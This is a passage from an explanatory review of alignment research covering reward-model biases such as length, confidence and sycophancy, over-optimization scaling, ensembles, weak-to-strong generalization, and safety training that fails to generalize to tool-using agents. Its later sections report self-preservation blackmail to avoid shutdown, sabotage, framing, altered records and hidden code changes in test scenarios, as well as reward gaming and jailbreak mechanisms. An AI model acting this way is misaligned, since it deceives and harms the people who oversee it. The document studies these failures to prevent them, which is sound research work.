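| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties barely reduced accuracy here, probably because the prompt stated the facts that determined a hotel's value. The quality of an essay or a piece of advice is harder to judge, so ties could reduce accuracy more in those cases.

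A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores the two answers equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs, used it to score a pool of ties, and kept those with the largest gaps between the two scores. This selection requires only running the model, not knowing what the spurious cues are. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so doubling a small gap makes the tie about four times as useful.

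When the correlation was reversed, accuracy on a version of the hotel task was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, the safer of two answers was always correct, and it usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Accuracy on that task was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The advantage of selected ties narrowed as their number approached the size of the whole pool.

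Both studies used controlled tasks and a language model with only 1 billion parameters. The researchers have not shown that ties reduce verbosity or sycophancy in a chatbot trained on natural preference data. Someone also has to recognize that two answers are equally good. Annotators who favour length might call a long answer equal to a better short one, and those ties would still teach the model to reward length. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one of the researchers accepts that ties cannot correct errors that remain in the most careful judgments available. Ties can still reduce the weight on features that mislead less careful judges. They are therefore a better remedy for cues that accompany quality than for annotators' own preferences.

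### Biases in current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their preference data to avoid it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the bias persists in five public reward models. Three come from the Skywork V2 series, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The others are a Llama model from the research institute AllenAI and an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

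For each school mathematics problem, the researchers took a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words on average). They had a language model expand the correct solution to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column gives the result for the expanded solutions after a correction that Fein and colleagues developed.

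| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, so its success with long solutions came from their length. The newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the model developers' efforts to remove the preference for length. The two Skywork Qwen models lost a similar amount of accuracy on long solutions, 12 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 14 at 8 billion.

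All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Even when an answer was wrong, the models usually scored the confident version higher. Training a chatbot on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

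To correct a bias, the researchers compare a reward model's internal activations on two sets of answers, such as long and short correct solutions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that tracks the cue. Before the model computes a score from its activations h, they remove the part that lies along p:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

Removing the uncertainty direction requires no retraining and only a few hundred examples, and it cut the average penalty for uncertainty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. When a reward model could identify the right answer, it still tended to score the confident version higher, so the correction did not make it reward hedging indiscriminately.

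The same method reduced some models' bias towards particular positions in a list of options. It could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. Fein and colleagues also found that scores correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely an answer matched the writing style of particular language models. They consider this bias too entangled with content for a simple correction.

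Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, removing the direction almost eliminated the correlation between length and score among solutions to the same problem, but raised mean accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Reweighting pairs and separating features

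Another approach keeps the existing preference pairs but changes how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's errors on RM-Bench. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct in the benchmark's easy comparisons and wrong in its hard ones, while the two answers in a normal comparison have the same style. The researchers calculated weights that should make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, then retrained it. They also tried a version with 15 separate targets, one for each of the three difficulty levels in each of five subject areas.

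| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17, but the gain on hard comparisons almost equalled the loss on easy ones. The model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often style misleads the model in use, and a chatbot in training can make style mislead it more often by adding length and formatting. Accuracy fell in both versions on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check because RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main results.

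The weights also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 without being recalculated, and worked partially in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that much of the bias comes from the preference data rather than the particular model trained on it. The weights can also help researchers find harmful side effects. Wang and colleagues traced a loss of accuracy on some safety questions to a small class of training pairs, and confirmed the cause by removing those pairs' influence.

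Causal representation methods try to separate the features that determine quality from spurious features that only accompany it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible under certain conditions. If developers can measure the spurious feature, as they can with length, they can look for features whose distribution does not change with it. If they do not know the spurious feature, they can compare annotators who rely on different sets of features and keep the features common to all of them. This works only if no spurious feature influences every annotator. If all annotators favour confident wording, for example, the method cannot distinguish confidence from a real component of quality.

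Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a reward model's internal representation into two parts and compute the score from only one of them. A second network tries to predict people's choices from the other part, and training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. They report more accurate reward models and better results from RLHF in mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But if length helps predict people's choices, this training favors moving information about length into the scored part, so the design doesn't guarantee that this part contains only what makes answers good.

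### When one correction creates another bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting one cue can make a chatbot exploit another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with the Skywork Llama 8B reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in an answer. They did four training runs without the penalty and four at each of two penalty levels.

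With the stronger penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the probability that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty had changed none of these three measures, so the penalty was responsible.

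Lamparth and colleagues explain that leaving out expressions of doubt makes an answer shorter, and reward models already favour confident answers. This is plausible, but the rise in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy. Shortening answers may also have directly reduced accuracy by removing reasoning or facts that the chatbot needed. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and neither did the chatbot's tendency to give in to users, so the damage was not general.

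Length can also correlate with sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than replies that did not, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A reward that favours short answers could therefore also favour endorsement, although this did not happen in the training experiment.

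Tests of reward models can miss such effects because they usually score a fixed set of answers, but a chatbot's answers change during training. As with sycophancy, the effect of a reward also depends on the starting model. A length penalty could improve a chatbot whose short answers are correct and harm one whose short answers are guesses, and a benchmark of other models' answers would not show the difference. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such benchmark can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

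A published length correction by Huang and colleagues reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a set of general prompts. But some prompts call for longer answers than others, so this correlation mixes differences between prompts with any preference for length among answers to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models scored longer answers lower after the correction. In three of them, this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction. One model also became 3.6 points less accurate at selecting the best of several solutions to mathematics problems. The correction by Fein and colleagues did better, improving the quality of selected answers to general prompts for four of the five reward models.

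Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve found better answers after training or selection but did not measure all the other features that could have changed. Little is therefore known about how often correcting one bias strengthens another.

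Tie training is a possible partial solution. The LessWrong post argues that ties that differ in many ways at once should reduce the weight on every spurious feature that varies, including those nobody has identified. The hotel experiments don't test this claim, because the ties varied the same details whose correlation the researchers later reversed. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* also proposes addressing several shortcuts together.

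Even a reward model corrected for several cues needs testing on the answers it leads a chatbot to give. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying it with at least two different starting chatbots, either by training them or by selecting their highest-scoring answers. Developers should then measure changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

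## Larger reward models and more preference data

Most methods for removing a cue leave the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data unchanged. Increasing either can also make a reward model harder to exploit. Experiments on this are some of the best evidence that scale fixes an alignment failure, though how much it helps depends on the labels.

### How size delays over-optimization

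When a chatbot trains against a reward model, its answers usually get better at first and then worse, while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the turning point depends on the reward model's size. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced human judgment with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against each of these models and scored the results with the gold model.

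Two formulas fitted the gold scores, one for choosing the best of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from the starting chatbot's. α sets how much optimization helps at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The divergence for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak therefore comes at about 150 answers. If β falls to 0.2, the peak is 25% higher and comes at about 1,400 answers.

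In the experiments, β fell smoothly as reward models grew, so larger ones led to better answers and allowed more optimization before quality declined. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, a reward model may also favour answers far longer than any that data covers. The question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" led to such a failure in the experiments. A reward model with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers. When it had 100 answers to choose from, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored much higher than "A sponge" and the gold model scored much lower.

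More preference data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same pairs four times made no difference, but using four times as many different pairs helped substantially. The chatbot's size mattered less. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Developers can also collect new labels as the chatbot changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β × d × ln k to the final gold score.

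In this setup, the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The researchers point out that over-optimization also comes from a mismatch between labels and what people want, which they did not test. A larger reward model would not correct that mismatch.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold scores. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model but did not prevent over-optimization.

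### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained on human labels show the same delay. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned these models into reward models, then trained chatbots to score highly on them, with a penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot. The table shows how a reward model larger than any of these scored the answers of chatbots trained on a dataset of helpful dialogues.

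| Penalty | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |

With the smallest reward models, answers got worse once the penalty fell below 0.1. With the largest, answers kept improving until the penalty reached 0.025, and their score dropped only slightly, to 2.25, at 0.01. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed some errors. A separate evaluator based on Google's PaLM 2 showed more over-optimization.

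The researchers then combined five reward models into an ensemble by averaging their scores. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistakes will not score well with the others. At a penalty of 0.025, an ensemble of the smallest models from different pretraining runs raised the result from −0.35 to 1.22. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning reached 0.04. For the largest models, the ensemble from different runs raised the result from 2.32 to 2.55.

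A single larger reward model can do about as well as an ensemble of smaller ones. When picking the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, one reward model with 3 billion parameters picked a summary that beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with 770 million parameters each, or 3.85 billion in total, did so 85.0% of the time. On the dialogues, with 32 answers to choose from, the ensemble was slightly ahead, with 79.2% against 77.9%.

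Scale did not make the reward models agree with each other. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 30% of the time at the smallest size and 26% at the largest. The human labels evidently did not determine how to score unusual summaries.

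Averaging could not remove mistakes that all the ensemble's members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training with 770-million-parameter reward models, the share of answers with lists rose to roughly half for three of the five individual models and for the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, although preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among members is a good warning sign in borderline cases, but that far from the training data all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Coste and colleagues, who had tested ensembles on synthetic labels, reached a more favourable conclusion.

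### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more preference data than either of these experiments. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The two answers in each pair responded to the same question, and the one with more net votes counted as better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the pairs, using each pair once.

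The source of the votes mattered more than the variety of subjects. In a preliminary test, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 84.4% accuracy on RewardBench when trained on StackExchange pairs, 77.0% when trained on Reddit pairs, and 69.0% when trained on Quora pairs. It reached 83.3% when trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site.

The main experiment measured the test loss, which is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct choice. The results differed between three groups of tests:

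- Planted flaws: one answer contains an inserted error, or reads well but is incomplete or off-topic. The loss fell as a power law at every size, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage.
- Known answers: the tests cover mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions. The largest model improved on all of them. The middle one improved a little on some and got worse on harder ones, including graduate-level science questions, and the smallest improved on none.
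- Subjective preferences: the choices come from Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators and GPT-4. More data did not lower the loss at any size and sometimes raised it. The 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the one with 7 billion.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the first group that some weaknesses of reward models come from too little data. Their analysis of length supports this. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed stable and the second rose. The model's scores correlated more strongly with length than the votes did, but this difference shrank as model size and the amount of data increased.

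This seems to conflict with the finding by Moya and colleagues that more pairs of the same kind do not remove a reward model's reliance on a cue. But they treat the model's ability to measure quality as fixed. If a large model learns to judge quality better from millions of examples, a cue such as length adds less information and gets less weight.

For the subjective tests, the researchers suggest that the model became more neutral about style while the tests continued to reward it. They checked this by adding differences in length, lists, headings and bold text to the model's scores, weighted to best predict the test labels. After this correction, the largest model did better than the middle one on the human judgments, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's, so style had hidden some of the benefit of size. Style explains less about why more data did not help, because even the corrected loss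 did not fall with more pairs. The correction also made little difference to the trained annotators' test, where the trend was just as flat. Chatbot users may want different things from StackExchange voters, in which case more StackExchange votes would not teach a model what chatbot users want.

The grading instructions also affected the results. The 72-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 256 chatbot answers on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is told to value concise answers, the model's choices kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only for the best answer from a human perspective, its choices were best after 0.6 million pairs.

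### Separating size from data

*WorldPM* varied both the number of parameters and the number of preference pairs. To show how each contributes, the table gives the style-corrected accuracy of models fine-tuned on the same 7,000 or so expert-labelled pairs, with and without StackExchange training first.

| Test | 7B | 7B with votes | 72B | 72B with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 78.9% | 86.6% | 83.1% | 89.8% |
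| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6% | 66.5% | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 57.7% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 69.3% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |

On planted flaws, the votes helped the smaller model more than a tenfold increase in parameters did. In mathematics, neither the votes nor the added parameters helped much alone, but together they added 6 points. The larger model apparently had more knowledge useful for judging solutions, but needed more than a few thousand pairs to learn to use it.

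The accuracy a model gains when its scores are corrected for style indicates how much it relied on style. On planted flaws, the correction added 15 points for the plain 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points for the plain 72-billion-parameter model, but only 4 points for either model after training on the votes. In this test, size and data therefore both reduced the reliance on style, and data reduced it more.

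The votes helped less when developers had plenty of other preference data. With about 800,000 pairs for fine-tuning, the votes still raised the largest model's accuracy in mathematics from 79.4% to 83.0%, but they no longer helped with planted flaws. Safety tests showed no consistent improvement. On one harmlessness test, the largest model's loss rose during training on the votes, perhaps because it became too cautious about questions that only sound harmful.

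The researchers also used the votes in a full RLHF run. First training the reward model on the votes raised the chatbot's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on Alibaba's internal coding test and from 73.5 to 78.1 in creative writing. None of these comparisons varied the amount of pretraining text, so they show only the effects of parameter count and preference data.

A filtering experiment shows that contrary labels do little harm in a large dataset as long as they are outnumbered, so more votes could help even though some were misleading. The researchers used an existing reward model to find pairs that it ranked the opposite way from the voters. A model trained only on a group of these pairs scored about 20% on RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet removing all such pairs from the full dataset raised accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.9%.

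### Learning from a weaker teacher

A student with better pretraining might still outperform a teacher that makes systematic mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than its teacher. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

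Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether weak-to-strong generalization still works when the training data are unbalanced. In the cats and dogs example, indoor dogs and outdoor cats are the minority. The teacher learns from a small labelled set with a minority share of l, then labels a large set with a minority share of u. The student learns only from the teacher's labels. The test set has a minority share of t.

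The theory uses linear regression on fixed pretrained features. In the simplest case, the student has ample data and its features for the background are unrelated to the teacher's. Their errors are then proportional to

teacher: p + m × (t − l)²

student: 1 + m × (u − l)²

where p, which is at least 2, grows with the number of background features the teacher uses, and m measures how sharply the two groups differ in those features. Suppose that p is 2, m is 20 and the test set is balanced, so that t is 0.5. If l and u are both 0.4, the teacher's error is 2.2 and the student's is 1. If u is only 0.1, the student's error rises to 2.8 and it does worse than its teacher, however many examples the teacher labels.

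Balancing the student's data can also make the student worse. With l and u both at 0.05, the teacher's error is 6.05 and the student's is 1, but raising u to 0.5 increases the student's error to 5.05. The teacher's mistakes largely cancel out for the student when the two sets have the same mix, and they cancel less as the mixes diverge, much as a fitted line is less reliable farther from the average of its own data. The student's gain over the teacher also shrinks when the two represent the background in similar ways, because the student can then reproduce more of the teacher's mistakes.

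Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with five pretrained image networks, pairing weaker ones as teachers with stronger ones as students and training only the last layer. They used Waterbirds and three similar datasets, including one of cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, raising the minority share of the student's data increased the gain in 7 to 10 of the ten pairs, depending on the dataset. When the teacher was trained on unbalanced data, students trained on equally unbalanced data still outperformed their teachers on average in all four datasets. Balancing the student's data reduced the gain in average accuracy in 7 to 9 of the ten pairs.

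The researchers also propose a remedy that does not require knowing which images belong to the minority. After the student learns from the teacher, they retrain it on the images it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the teacher less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, selecting images by confidence discarded a disproportionate share of minority images, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's mix.

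These students overcame the effects of scarce and unbalanced data, which is easier than overcoming biased feedback. In the theory, the labels given to the teacher contain only random noise, and a teacher with unlimited labels would make no mistakes. If people consistently preferred agreeable wrong answers, the teacher would learn that preference and pass it on, and the student could not remove it by averaging out random errors. The networks also differed in architecture and pretraining method, so the experiments do not show how much a student gains from scale alone.

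## Safety training that covers fewer situations than pretraining

Even accurate labels cover only some of the situations a model can handle. Pretraining on web text gives a model some ability in dozens of languages, computer code, and many specialist tasks and document formats. Safety training, which comes later and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful actions, uses far less data. If that data consists mostly of ordinary conversations, the model may behave well in conversation but badly elsewhere.

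### Ability that outruns safety

In 2023, three researchers proposed two reasons why people could still misuse chatbots after safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and some requests bring these aims into conflict. The second is that safety training generalizes less widely than ability, so a model can be competent with kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. Prompts designed around these two causes drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to every request in a set taken from the developers' own safety tests. Both models are long out of date, but the training methods behind the argument have changed less.

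The researchers argued that scale alone would not remove either cause. A larger model with conflicting aims still has to trade one against another. The second cause can get worse with scale. Suppose there are 100 kinds of situation in which someone might ask for something harmful. A small model can help in 50 of them, and its safety training works in 45 of those, which leaves 5 where it can do harm. A larger model can help in 90, and the same safety training works in 60 of those, up from 45, but that leaves 30 where it can do harm.

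If safety training had instead worked in 88 of the 90, the number would have fallen to 2. So the argument depends on how far safety generalizes compared with ability in larger models, and only experiments can show that. The researchers concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Safety training on chat may not carry over to agents, which are language models that can call tools (functions that act on other software, for example by placing a trade or opening a patient's record). Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that training on chat-like prompts repaired a misaligned model's behaviour in chat but not in agent tasks.

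In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in five open models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave the models each request both as a plain chat message and in versions with tools available. They used fixed rules to check whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it lacked a required approval. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests in chat, and how often they made an unsafe call for a request they had refused in chat. The last column gives this unsafe-call rate when the developer's instructions included safety reminders.

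| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |

The gap did not follow model size. But the five models come from five developers with different training methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Command R's low rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

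The prompts for agents mentioned tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found many more violations with tools even when the prompts were identical to ones that models had refused in text, which suggests that the wording does not explain the whole gap. In *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), models sometimes refused a request in words and carried it out with a tool call in the same response.

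Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models, and in each one they found a direction in the internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. Activity along this direction was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. But restoring the activity to its level in chat removed only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. It removed 90% in Gemma, nearly always because the model stopped calling tools. They found no way of strengthening the activity that removed almost all unsafe calls without also blocking many harmless ones or garbling the output. Amplifying what a model learned in chat therefore looks like a poor substitute for training it on tool use.

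### Why safe behaviour may be harder to extend

Safety training on some agent tasks may not make a model safe on others. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the difficulty comes partly from safety itself, because the way to do a task safely can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the way to do it at all.

They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. An agent steers a system that follows linear equations, and the task specifies how costly each kind of deviation is. The safe agent must also perform as well as possible under the worst disturbances within a fixed limit. For each task there is a best rule for choosing actions, and the Lipschitz constant L measures how sharply that rule can change from one task to another:

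change in the best rule ≤ L × change in the task

Under certain technical conditions, L can be arbitrarily larger for the safe agent than for the one that ignores disturbances.

Suppose an agent faces a new task at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest one in its training, and reuses the rule it learned there. If L is 2, that rule is off by at most 0.2. If L is 20, it can be off by as much as 2, and the developer would need a training task within 0.01 of the new one to bring the limit back down to 0.2. If tasks vary along three independent dimensions, spacing the training tasks ten times more closely takes about a thousand times as many.

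Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They tested the control problem, a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid dangerous regions or cope with disturbances, and a Llama 3.2 language model that handled customer records and requests. In all three settings, the two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

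The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case, and a learner that finds the pattern behind the rules can do much better than one that copies the nearest example. The constant also depends on how the agent represents tasks. Two tasks that look alike may need very different precautions, and a representation that places them far apart would make the safe rule easier to learn. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for such representations. Larger pretrained models may already have them, in which case scale would help safety training generalize.

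### Which added training helped Claude

Anthropic has described an attempt to close the gap in its own models. In 2025, it tested models from several developers in fictional scenarios that gave an agent a reason to do harm. In the best-known scenario, the agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

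Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had gaps where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tool use. When they put a smaller model through a reduced version of the safety training, its misbehaviour as an agent fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were continuing a story about another AI.

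This is good evidence against the first explanation, because safety training that rewarded the behaviour should have increased it. It is weaker evidence against the second. The reinforcement learning runs that Kutasov and colleagues describe used environments aimed at harmlessness, so they could not reveal a harmful effect of training for coding or other abilities. The explanation they prefer also combines two sources of failure: safety data that lacked agent tasks, and pretraining text that contained stories in which AI systems behave badly.

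The experiment compared several kinds of added data by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI does no harm | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
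| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of scenarios closely resembled the tests and always showed the right behaviour, but training on it reduced the rate only slightly. To produce the second set, the researchers gave the model extra instructions to think about ethics and openness, then removed those instructions before training on its answers. The second set reduced the rate far more, with about the same amount of data.

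The advice data resembled the tests least. In each example, a user described a reasonable goal that could be achieved by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model answered in an ordinary chat without tools. Training on this data matched the result of the largest set of scenarios with about 1/28 of the tokens. Quality also mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

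Chat data could fix behaviour in agent tasks if it taught the right reasons, so the missing coverage was not simply a matter of format. This partly answers the pessimism of Slutzky and colleagues. A model that learns a principle may be able to work out the safe action in a new task without the examples from similar tasks that it would need if it had only copied actions.

Training on scenarios like the test can improve the test result without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never committed blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios.

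Kutasov and colleagues found that adding variety to safety training helped even when the variety seemed irrelevant. They added tool descriptions and more varied developer instructions to safety environments in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Training on a mix that included the modified environments reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests faster, by a small but significant margin. The researchers made both additions together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

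Improvements of this kind can last. In Anthropic's experiments, models that started reinforcement learning with better behaviour kept their lead throughout, though this training also targeted harmlessness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a harder test, in which agents kept the gains from the study's own safety training after later training for helpfulness.

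Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never committed blackmail in the original test. This result is stronger evidence of safe behavior in recent models than in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the only two released models trained on similar scenarios. A perfect score on one test also doesn't show that a model will behave well in other situations. In a summer 2026 follow-up, Anthropic describes agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

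### Model size and hostile inputs

Anthropic's experiments did not vary model size systematically. The best evidence on size comes from a different coverage problem, inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether film reviews are positive. They then measured how often an automated attack could make a classifier misclassify an example it had previously got right.

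Before the models had any training on such attacks, larger ones were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million parameters. When the task was to identify the longer of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two of four tasks.

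Chance also played a large part. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early report from the same project, found that differences between training runs could outweigh a doubling of model size, and sometimes a tenfold increase.

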